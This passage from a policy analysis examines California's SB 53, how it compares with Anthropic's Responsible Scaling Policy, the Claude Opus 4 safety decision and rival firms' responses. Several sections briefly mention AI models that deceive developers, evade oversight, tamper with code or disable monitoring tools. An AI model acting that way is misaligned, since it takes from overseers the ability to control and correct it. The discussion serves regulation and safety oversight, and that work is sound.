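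Musk came closer than Amodei to asking for SB 1047 to pass, but he did so in a personal post. Amodei weighed the bill in his letter without asking the governor to sign it. Anthropic was therefore the first major developer to endorse a California frontier AI bill formally, as a company and without reservations about whether it should pass, though it was not the first to side with Wiener in public. When Anthropic backed SB 53, Wiener said that it was often hard to tell where AI companies would stand on safety issues, but "never Anthropic". This was generous, given Amodei's doubts about Wiener's previous bill.

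### Whether the endorsement changed the outcome

Anthropic has claimed some credit for SB 53. On the day Newsom signed the bill, Jack Clark, a co-founder and the head of policy, said Anthropic was proud to have worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table". KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported his statement. In his 2026 essay, Amodei listed SB 53 among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass.

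The votes give little support to this claim. Both houses passed the final text by wide margins, and the committee had unanimously approved a stricter version in July, two months before the endorsement. A frontier developer's support may have made it easier for some legislators to vote yes, but the bill probably did not need their votes.

The main obstacle was getting Newsom's signature. KQED suggested on 8 September that Anthropic's support "may help convince" him. By then Wiener had negotiated the amendments with the administration, which is the most likely reason Newsom signed. When he signed, Newsom said the law struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive. Wiener thanked him for convening the Working Group and for "working with us to refine the legislation". Neither credited Anthropic in the statements KQED quoted, although politicians rarely credit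 a company for a law that regulates it.

The endorsement could still have mattered to Newsom. He had vetoed SB 1047 after fierce opposition from the industry, and he could now point to a large San Francisco developer that wanted to be regulated. Amodei's qualified support in 2024 had not saved that bill, so a firm endorsement may have mattered more. This can't be tested without knowing what Newsom would have done otherwise.

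There is better evidence that Anthropic influenced the text. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold, matching the one in Anthropic's proposal. The committee wrote in its analysis that the threshold would avoid overburdening smaller startups, the same reason that Amodei later gave. The match does not prove that the committee took the idea from Anthropic, and the final threshold was five times higher. But Anthropic already ran a voluntary framework, so it had plenty to offer legislators who were trying to write one into law.

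### How much the endorsement cost

One objection is that Anthropic gave up very little by supporting a rule it already met. Anthropic practically conceded this when it wrote that the bill would "formalize" what it and others were doing. The law did add some work, such as regularly sending a state agency summaries of the risks from models in internal use. But rivals that published less would have to change more, so the law might even have helped Anthropic compete with them. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in October David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of seeking "regulatory capture", which Amodei denied.

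The timing is also consistent with the objection. Anthropic had hedged on SB 1047, which could have blocked its releases, and it endorsed SB 53 only after Wiener had removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty. It is not known whether Anthropic would have backed the stricter July text.

But endorsing the bill had drawbacks for Anthropic. The company had been able to depart from its own safety policy without breaking any law, and it asked the state to end that freedom for itself and its rivals. It was also selling to federal agencies, including the Department of War, and risked angering an administration that opposed state AI laws. If it had only wanted credit for being responsible, it could have kept publishing the RSP and stayed neutral on the bill, with even fewer drawbacks.

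Anthropic's choices are consistent with both the objection and Amodei's explanation that strict rules were premature until the risks became clearer. Its response to a rule that could stop it from doing something it wanted to do would help distinguish the two. In his 2026 essay, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block or reverse their release, which would restrict Anthropic far more than SB 53 does. That counts against the objection, though making a proposal commits the company to less than supporting a bill that is about to pass.

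## How closely the law's framework duty matches the Responsible Scaling Policy

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the bill would turn existing practice into law. The framework duty is in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and the company's own rules at the time were in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. The two texts cover nearly the same subjects, but the policy committed Anthropic to specific safeguards, while the law lets each company choose its safeguards and gives the state power to enforce them. SB 53's penalties did not yet apply to the commitments in Anthropic's policy.

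### The ten topics

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten topics. Anthropic had already written about all ten, though only briefly about some.

| Topic in the law | What RSP 2.2 contained | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National and international standards, industry best practice | Named security standards, but none for testing models | Partial |
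| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Two for weapons and two for automated AI research, but none for cyberattacks | Partial |
| 3. Mitigations | Detailed ASL-3 safeguards, with ASL-4 still to come | Close |
| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Written reports to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Close for release, partial for internal use |
| 5. Third parties | Outside experts, independent security tests and a yearly review of procedures | Close |
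| 6. Updating the framework | Board approval and a public change log | Close |
| 7. Security of unreleased weights | A full security standard that left some attackers out of scope | Close |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | Plans and drills for stolen weights and severe jailbreaks, but not for a model that deceives its developer | Partial |
| 9. Internal governance | A responsible officer, anonymous reporting and regular updates to the board | Close |
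| 10. Risks from internal use | Some controls on use by staff, but no regular assessment of that use | Partial |

### Thresholds and safeguards

Version 2.2 had four capability thresholds, two for weapons and two for automated research. A model reaches the lower weapons threshold if it can help people with basic technical training, and the higher one if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic defined substantial help as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. For automated research, the lower threshold is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The higher one is the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress, to roughly two years of average progress in one.

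The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes three dangers: expert help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or serious crimes, and a model that evades control. Anthropic's thresholds covered only the first. The company listed cyberattacks as a capability that needed investigation, and said it might test for them before or after release.

The policy's closest provision on models that evade control was a requirement attached to the lower research threshold. Once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. The policy also cited a system that tries to subvert its operators' goals as an example of a future risk that might require changes.

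The RSP was broader than the law in one respect, because it covered automated AI research, which is not one of the law's three dangers. A company could therefore automate most of its research department without creating a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, unless the model also posed one of those dangers.

Anthropic could probably have submitted version 2.2 unchanged as its frontier AI framework, as far as its thresholds are concerned, because the law requires a company to describe the thresholds it uses and does not specify which ones it must have. But a framework with no threshold for autonomous cyberattacks would have been awkward to defend, since the law names them as a catastrophic risk.

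The texts agree more closely on how to measure danger, since both count the danger that AI adds. Anthropic compared what an attacker could do with full access to the model against what the same person could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. SB 53 excludes publicly available information, which has a similar effect.

The RSP described mitigations in far more detail than the law requires. A model that crossed the lower weapons threshold had to meet two ASL-3 standards. The deployment standard, meant to stop users from getting dangerous help, had seven criteria, including layered defences, attack tests by experts and a way to fix newly discovered weaknesses quickly. The security standard was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic expected the higher weapons threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards but had not yet written them.

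### Who decides and who checks

When Anthropic fully tested a model, its staff wrote a Capability Report. If they thought the model fell well short of the next threshold, they had to explain why in the report. If the model needed stronger protection, they also wrote a Safeguards Report, in which they argued that the protections met the standard. These reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for a decision.

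The law's fourth topic covers the same step, a review of tests and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and also applies it to the decision to use a model extensively inside the company. Anthropic's deployment standards applied to employees as well as customers, but the policy had no separate decision for when staff began using a new model widely.

Anthropic also promised more outside checking than SB 53 requires. About once a year, it would commission a third party to review whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments, much like the annual audit that legislators had just removed from SB 53. The reviewer would not judge whether Anthropic's safety decisions were right, and the company expected to revise the list of commitments under review. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties. A company that includes an outside review in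 its frontier AI framework must carry it out, but the law does not require the company to include one.

The rules on updating are also similar, though Anthropic's were stricter on timing. Once the board had approved a change, the company had to publish the new version before it took effect. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material modification to publish the new text. But the law also requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Anthropic had promised to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards annually and to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, but had not scheduled an annual review of the whole policy.

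The sixth topic also requires a company to explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Anthropic had a numerical rule for when to rerun its full tests. It reran them when a model's measured gains were equivalent to at least four times more "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. A company could adapt a rule like this for SB 53, though Anthropic's was designed to trigger testing rather than publication.

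Anthropic's policy already covered most of the ninth topic, internal governance. Staff could report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to set up a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees, former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns publicly.

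### Security, incidents and internal use

On standards, the first topic, Anthropic's policy covered security well but little else. It cited well-known security standards, including ISO 42001, SOC 2 and NIST 800-53, and guidance on protecting model weights. It cited no standard for measuring whether a model is dangerous, probably because no accepted one existed.

The seventh topic covers theft and tampering by "internal or external parties". The ASL-3 security standard aimed to protect against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It did not cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. The change that took effect on 14 May also excluded two more kinds of attacker:

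- **Sophisticated insiders**, meaning people with standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.
- **State-compromised insiders.** The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated" ones.

Anthropic explained in its change log that the threats behind the lower weapons threshold did not justify protecting against the people its security standard no longer covered. That may be right, but those people include the employees who could most easily steal the weights. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it requires a company to describe its practices for stopping theft by insiders but sets no minimum for how good they must be.

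Anthropic had promised procedures and drills for certain emergencies, including a security incident involving model weights, severe jailbreaks (ways around a model's protections) and a pause in training. As an example of a quick response, it listed the ability to refer misuse to law enforcement where appropriate. But the RSP had no plan for a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which is one of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the law, and it did not promise to report incidents to any government.

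The law's requirements go furthest beyond what Anthropic had already written on the tenth topic, internal use. A developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. For internal use, Version 2.2 relied mainly on access controls and monitoring. The affirmative case on misaligned goals would have covered much of what the law requires, but Anthropic had to write one only after a model could replace an entry-level researcher. A model could cause trouble inside a company well before that, for example by tampering with code or disabling a monitoring tool.

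### What the law adds

The largest addition SB 53 makes is a legal duty for a company to comply with its own framework. Before the law, Anthropic investigated possible breaches of the RSP itself and took whatever corrective action it thought appropriate. If a passage in the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next update. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, and a court can interpret the framework. A company can still write an interpretation rule into its framework, but a court may not follow it.

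The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements extends beyond the documents it requires, so it could apply to a blog post or a speech. Without this rule, a company could publish an accurate framework and then mislead people about whether it was following that framework. The RSP had no such rule, though Anthropic promised to publish periodic information about internal reports of non-compliance.

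SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification when it makes a material change to its framework. Anthropic had promised only to record the differences between versions in a change log. But it also gave reasons in the log, as it did for the insider exclusions, so the requirement probably adds little to what Anthropic already does. The requirement matters more for a company that would rather replace its old framework without comment.

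SB 53 also requires public disclosure in some cases where Anthropic's policy might have led only to a private briefing. Anthropic had committed to publishing summaries of its reports when it deployed a model, but if it used a model only in a limited deployment, without a public release, it expected to share the details with the US government instead. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to any third party, except when access is given mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company that sells a frontier model to a few selected customers therefore has to publish a transparency report.

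SB 53 also requires companies to send regular summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services. Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, but not to report at regular intervals. The duty still depends partly on the company's choices, because it covers "any assessment" of internal-use risk and doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be.

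### What the law leaves to each company

In the RSP, Anthropic publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Version 2.2 explained what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 protection that wasn't ready:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler interim measures, such as blocking certain answers, as long as these gave the same level of assurance.
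2. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem was the security of the weights, it would delete them.
3. Anthropic would pause the training of any model that was at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

SB 53 contains none of these steps. It has no duty to pause, no rule against releasing a dangerous model and no list of safeguards. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, contrasts it with SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements before training began. The explainer describes SB 53 as focusing on deployment, which is broadly fair, although the framework must also cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights.

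The Legislature seems to have known that disclosure was not enough by itself. One of the act's opening findings, in AGORA's copy, is that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but a finding does not create a duty of care. The act does set a small minimum by defining a frontier AI framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. A company with a few cautious procedures could probably meet that definition easily, though one that wrote only that it took safety seriously would struggle to.

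Anthropic's promise to wait also depended partly on what competitors did. Under a footnote in its policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and the rival's actions posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The board could also amend the policy whatever competitors did. SB 53 would have supported the promise only as long as Anthropic kept it in a framework that the law covered.

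This gives companies a reason to make fewer precise promises. Before SB 53, a precise promise carried few legal risks and could earn a company trust. Under SB 53, a company could violate the law by breaking any precise promise in its frontier AI framework. Anthropic's security standard, for instance, included an expectation that 5% to 10% of employees would work on security or related jobs. If a company of 1,000 people had 52 in those jobs, three resignations would lower the share from 5.2% to 4.9%. A lawyer would advise the company to leave the number out, or at least to keep calling it an expectation.

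There is also a reasonable argument for a law that leaves such details open, because a statute that copied the numbers in Anthropic's 2023 policy would have been out of date within about a year. That policy committed the company to running its tests every three months, using 1% of its computing resources to draw out a model's abilities, and keeping a sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic dropped all three commitments in October 2024. The three-month schedule had made its teams test often when they needed time to improve the tests, and the science was not mature enough to justify a precise buffer.

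But that argument is strongest against fixed numbers for testing. It doesn't rule out a law that requires a company to set its own threshold for stopping. The 2024 Seoul commitments already included roughly that.

### Claude Opus 4 under both texts

Anthropic announced its first use of the ASL-3 standard on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*), eight days after version 2.2 took effect. It applied the standard to Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, and released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

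Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes the tests behind the decision. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and the average score was 25% for the control group, 42% for the group using Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group using Opus 4.

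Anthropic's threat analysis had treated an improvement of up to 2.8 times as an acceptable risk and one of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 improved scores by 2.53 times, within the acceptable range, and every participant made critical errors. But Anthropic decided the result was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

That was a sensible reading of a small trial. The company reported the averages for the control and Opus 4 groups with a margin of plus or minus 13 points. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the improvement would have been 2.8-fold.

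The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as reassuring and scores above 80% as a sign that a model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, the model beat the experts on 17, well below the 27 that Anthropic considered worrying. However, the company thought this test was unreliable because people graded the answers by hand.

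The internal process followed the RSP. The Frontier Red Team tested Opus 4 and wrote the report, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided. They could not show that the model fell well short of the lower weapons threshold, so the policy required them to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. They also had to confirm that it didn't need ASL-4 safeguards.

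Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* called the decision to activate the safeguards proactive, consistent with a policy that allows the company to use a higher standard than it is sure it needs. Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards before it had the results. But once it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, the RSP required them. The distinction would matter under SB 53 because a company violates its framework by skipping a required step but not by skipping an optional one.

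Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists what the company did about each criterion of the two standards. To prevent misuse, the company used additional AI models that monitored Opus 4's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. The measures protecting the weights were part of a set of more than 100 new security controls. For example, any employee who needed access to the weights had to get approval from a second person. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, since the weights are large and a slow leak is easier to catch. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security, just inside its expected range.

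SB 53 was not law in May 2025, and even if it had been, it might not have applied in full to Anthropic. The company's revenue run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, so its 2024 revenue was probably lower and might not have passed $500 million. This comparison assumes that Anthropic was a large frontier developer, that Opus 4 passed the computing threshold, and that RSP 2.2 was Anthropic's frontier AI framework.

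The law would then have required Anthropic to apply the ASL-3 safeguards. Releasing Opus 4 with only ASL-2 protection would have breached its own framework, and the Attorney General could have sued. The false statement rule would have covered its claims about the safeguards, including the 5.2%. The system card could have served as the transparency report, since it already summarised the risk assessments and their results and described the role of outside testers such as Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Anthropic withheld some weapons thresholds and results because they were sensitive, and it would have had to justify redacting them from a legally required report.

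If a rival had built the same model and got the same results, but its framework required stronger safeguards only after a test clearly showed that a model had crossed a threshold, the mixed results would not have triggered them. The rival could have released the model with its ordinary protections, published a summary of the 2.53 figure and the other results, and complied with SB 53. The disclosure would have had some value, since the public would have known about the danger and customers or officials might have objected, but the law would have given the state no way to stop the release. The legal outcome depends on whether the company or the public bears the risk when tests are inconclusive, and SB 53 lets the company decide that.

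SB 53 would also have required little of Anthropic just before and after the release of Opus 4. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May and relied on the narrower version eight days later. Under SB 53 it would have had to publish the new text and a justification, and it had already published both. It also warned that it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 protection if further testing showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. The RSP allowed this, so under SB 53 the return would have been a decision under the framework, not a material change that Anthropic had to justify within 30 days.

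### Where the law's model came from

Anthropic wanted the RSP to influence legislation. In the policy, it said it hoped the RSP would serve as a prototype for other companies and perhaps "inform regulators about possible best practices". The law's topics also follow the order of the RSP's process, in which a company sets thresholds, tests against them, applies safeguards and reviews everything before release. This similarity alone doesn't show that California copied Anthropic.

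In its findings, the Legislature instead credited "the major artificial intelligence developers" with making it an industry best practice to create, use and publish voluntary frameworks. It added that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, so the state needed mandatory reporting. Wiener's office had likewise described the bill as writing several companies' commitments into law.

The finding is a bit generous, given the gaps METR had found in companies' frameworks, but it is right that the practice was no longer limited to Anthropic. In May 2025 a critic wrote, in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, that other leading AI companies had followed with their own versions of the policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites 2024 frameworks by Magic, an American startup, and NAVER, a South Korean internet company.

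The rival frameworks also had many of the same parts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the company promised to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations for each category of risk and its reasons for releasing a model. For a model above its "High" threshold, OpenAI would also describe the safeguards. That is at least as close to the law's transparency report as Anthropic's promise to publish summaries. Google had its own thresholds, called critical capability levels. The law allows "multiple-tiered thresholds", a phrase that fits all three companies' schemes, including Anthropic's numbered levels. The law uses none of the RSP's distinctive terms, such as AI Safety Levels or required safeguards.

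The act's wording points more directly to the Working Group as a source. Several of its findings repeat the main principles of the group's report almost word for word, including those on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues also called for companies to be open about how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft by people inside and outside the company. The law's seventh topic uses the same phrase and also covers both insiders and outsiders.

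The law's tenth topic, on internal use, has a similar parallel. It includes the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The report warned that capable AI systems might circumvent "oversight mechanisms" and argued that oversight should extend to internal testing, noting that biosecurity rules govern laboratory research whether or not anyone releases the results. Anthropic's RSP covered this topic least, so it is an unlikely source for the law's wording.

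The report drew on company practice, though. Bommasani and colleagues noted that many AI companies had published frameworks with thresholds that trigger safety measures, and they wanted policy to ensure that developers followed through on them. Anthropic therefore influenced the law mostly indirectly, through an industry practice that the Working Group thought the state could build on. Anthropic said the RSP had also drawn on outside sources, namely METR's idea and emerging government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

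The duty to comply came instead from SB 1047, Wiener's vetoed bill, because no company had offered to let the state punish it for breaking its own policy. Wiener kept that duty but dropped the state's standard for what a protocol had to achieve.

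## How rival developers, trade groups and safety advocates responded in 2025

Anthropic was the only large developer to ask California to pass SB 53. OpenAI wanted Governor Newsom to accept other commitments in place of state rules, and Meta praised the law only after he signed it. The main technology trade groups opposed the bill or asked for changes that Wiener did not make. Most safety advocates supported it, although some regretted how much he had conceded.

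### OpenAI's alternative to a state law

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, four weeks before Anthropic's endorsement. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not mention SB 53 by name, but his request would have emptied its framework duty of most of its force. He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had done either of these things:

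- signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act;
- made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for national security risks.

OpenAI would have qualified almost immediately, because it had announced a week earlier that it intended to sign the code and had already committed to working with CAISI.

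Lehane's best argument was that some safety tests require sensitive information and national security specialists, which federal agencies have and a state does not. California's disaster agency could hardly judge whether a model's answers about a nerve agent went beyond what a hostile government already knew. Companies would also save work if several governments accepted the same documents. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures could become a patchwork that slowed innovation without improving safety.

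Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework. Neither job requires the state to test models or have classified information. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the pseudonymous Substack writer nomadsvagabonds accepted that the state should not run tests on classified threats, but argued that it could require published frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

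The same writer distinguished harmonisation from substitution. If California harmonised its rules with Europe's, it would align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork but keep its own power to enforce. Lehane was asking for substitution, in which a company that had joined one scheme would automatically satisfy the other. Neither scheme on his list was equivalent to SB 53. A CAISI agreement is voluntary, its results can stay secret, and California cannot enforce it. The EU's code is backed by binding law, but European officials enforce that law, and nomadsvagabonds pointed out that the code makes public disclosure largely optional.

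If OpenAI promised in its framework to run a certain weapons test before every major release, then skipped the test for one model, the Attorney General could sue under SB 53. Under Lehane's proposal, the Attorney General would have no case, because OpenAI's signature on the European code would count as compliance even if no European official ever looked into the missing test. A CAISI agreement alone would also have counted, so a company could have complied without publishing a framework.

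SB 53 contains a much narrower version of Lehane's idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept reporting under a federal standard, but according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that standard must be at least as strict as the state's and aimed at catastrophic risk. California would therefore compare the contents of the two rules, whereas Lehane wanted it to accept a developer's signature.

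Lehane also warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that OpenAI blamed for making it dramatically harder to build housing in the state. The comparison is weak because CEQA involves reviews of individual projects, and opponents can use it in court to delay them. SB 53 has no approval step and gives the state no power to stop a release. Lehane's request that California exempt smaller developers was more reasonable, but the July version of the bill already exempted those with revenue of $100 million or less.

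Lehane's point about China is stronger. He wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors. Wiener answered that the law covers any company doing business in California, wherever it is based. The state would struggle, though, to collect a penalty from a developer with no assets in the United States. Still, the advantage to a Chinese rival would be small, because OpenAI already published a framework and system cards. Lehane also gave no example of a proposed California standard that conflicted with a European or federal one.

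Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, wrote on X that the letter was "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53 and AI policy generally", according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*.

OpenAI may have had more success in private. KQED linked to a Politico article on the September amendments whose web address refers to "apparent input from OpenAI, others". Such input would fit the direction of the changes, but the address does not show which changes OpenAI wanted.

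### What the developers said after the signing

When Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*. Its spokesperson added the condition "if implemented correctly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI praised the part of the law closest to what Lehane had requested and did not mention that California had rejected his other requests. The company went much further in August 2026, when it asked California for more regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

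After the signing, Meta's spokesperson called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. The statement came too late to help the bill pass and committed Meta to nothing beyond what the law already required. Meta had taken no public position while the bill was pending, and it does not appear on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, citing Politico, found that neither Meta nor OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill. KQED wrote on the day of the signing that other AI developers had got behind Wiener's effort this time, which overstates their support.

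*California's newly signed AI law*, a press analysis citing the New York Times, reported that Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had pledged up to $200 million to two super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The money was meant to support politicians friendly to the AI industry. nomadsvagabonds also linked OpenAI, through its co-founder Greg Brockman, to a campaign of more than $100 million against state regulation.

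These sums are very large next to SB 53's penalties, since it would take 200 maximum fines to reach $200 million. The companies are unlikely to have spent so much to escape this one law. They were more likely worried about what other states, or later California laws, might require.

Google, Microsoft and xAI are also missing from both of the committee's lists, and neither KQED nor Lima-Strong quoted them on the signing. None of the three is known to have taken a public position on SB 53 in 2025. Anthropic had said Google DeepMind and Microsoft already did something similar to what the bill required, so those two companies may have thought it harmless. xAI's silence is a little surprising, since its owner, Elon Musk, had said a year earlier that California should probably pass the much stricter SB 1047.

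A developer that stays silent on a bill, or even praises it, may not be neutral or fully supportive, because it may pay dues to a trade group that opposes the bill on its members' behalf. Lima-Strong noted that the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, which both campaigned against SB 53, counted some of the AI developers as members. But trade groups have many members with different interests, so not every objection they made can be attributed to any one developer.

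### Andreessen Horowitz and the fear of fifty laws

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, was the clearest critic among the individual firms. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, told Reuters that the biggest danger of SB 53 was the precedent it set. He said that if states took the lead from the federal government, startups would face a "patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that they lacked the resources to handle, according to Industry Insider — California.

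This argument is stronger against fifty such laws than against SB 53 itself. A startup that trains no model above 10^26 operations has no duties under the act. One that exceeds that threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue has only the basic duties, which carry no fines. McCune acknowledged after the signing that the law had "some thoughtful provisions" for startups, but he still thought it risked squeezing them out and entrenching the biggest companies, even though only the biggest have to write frameworks.

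The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on what the laws require. Disclosure rules are fairly easy to combine. If ten states required a framework on the same ten topics, a company could publish one document for all of them. A company could also meet different reporting deadlines by working to the shortest. New York's RAISE Act, as the committee's September analysis described it, would have required a report within 72 hours of learning of an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Costs rise when states define incidents differently, because someone has to check each event against each definition, which is harder for a company with few lawyers.

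McCune also complained that SB 53 regulates how the technology is developed, which is partly true. The law requires large developers to write and follow a framework that covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights, though it does not tell anyone how to train a model. The alternative is to leave development alone and punish harmful uses. This can work well for fraud or harassment, since the police can catch the person responsible and a court can compensate the victim. It works much less well for the events SB 53 covers, such as the release of a pathogen, because prosecution cannot undo the deaths.

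Andreessen Horowitz also argued that state AI laws could be unconstitutional because they placed excessive burdens on interstate commerce, according to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states, and courts have inferred from this that a state may not burden such trade too heavily or favour its own businesses. SB 53 treats Californian and out-of-state companies alike, so a challenger would have to show that the burden is excessive. That looks difficult, because the law mainly requires developers to publish and follow a document that the largest ones mostly had already. The argument would have been stronger against SB 1047, whose release ban could in practice have kept a model off the market in every state.

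### The trade groups' joint letter

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), CCIA and TechNet, a network of technology executives, took an "oppose unless amended" position, meaning they would drop their opposition if legislators made certain changes. The committee printed much of their joint letter in its analysis for the 11 September hearing. The groups thanked legislators for several improvements in the 5 September amendments, including the change to the level of detail that frameworks had to contain. That change removed the words "in specific detail" and was one of the changes that made frameworks harder to enforce.

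#### Company size

Their first objection was that the bill should regulate dangerous models, whoever makes them. In support, they quoted the warning about size thresholds from the governor's expert Working Group, along with its example of DeepSeek. Under SB 53, a company with $400 million in revenue would not have to publish or follow a framework, even if its model could guide someone through a biological attack.

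The groups overstated the gap, though. They wrote that the bill covered models above the computing threshold only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue, but smaller frontier developers had kept some duties. The Working Group had also worried that a size test would catch large companies in other industries that were merely experimenting with AI, but under SB 53 a bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it also trains a frontier model.

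A law based purely on a model's danger would have its own problem, because someone would have to measure the danger before anyone knew whether the law applied. Even Anthropic's weapons trial for Claude Opus 4 was inconclusive, and a startup would have to run similar tests just to find out whether it was covered.

The industry disagreed over how the bill should treat small developers. OpenAI's Lehane asked California to exempt them, and McCune of Andreessen Horowitz was mainly concerned about the burden on startups, while CalChamber and its allies complained that the bill let small developers off. Wiener could not have satisfied both sides, and chose a compromise with two tiers. The Department of Technology may later recommend criteria based on what models can do.

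#### Models that other people modify

Developers and hobbyists regularly adapt models made by others, and the three groups wanted the bill to say that a frontier developer's duties end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model. They argued that otherwise nobody would know who was accountable. This matters most to companies that publish their models' weights, because they cannot control or see what people do with the copies.

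The concern is fair for incident reporting. If a stranger retrains a published model and the new version deceives its operator, it is unclear whether the incident involves one of the original developer's models. The law reduces the problem slightly by starting the 15-day reporting period only when the developer discovers the incident.

The exemption would have gone too far for the framework duty. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one to which the developer's own work, including its decision to release the model, would materially contribute. The committee's summary of the bill defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, "modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer that releases weights therefore has to consider foreseeable modifications when it assesses the release. For example, a developer might know that anyone with a modest budget can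 remove a model's refusals within days, and that the modified model gives expert help with pathogens. Under the groups' proposal, that danger could fall outside the developer's duties because someone else would remove the refusals, even though the developer could foresee the danger and was the only party able to prevent it.

#### Trade secrets and security

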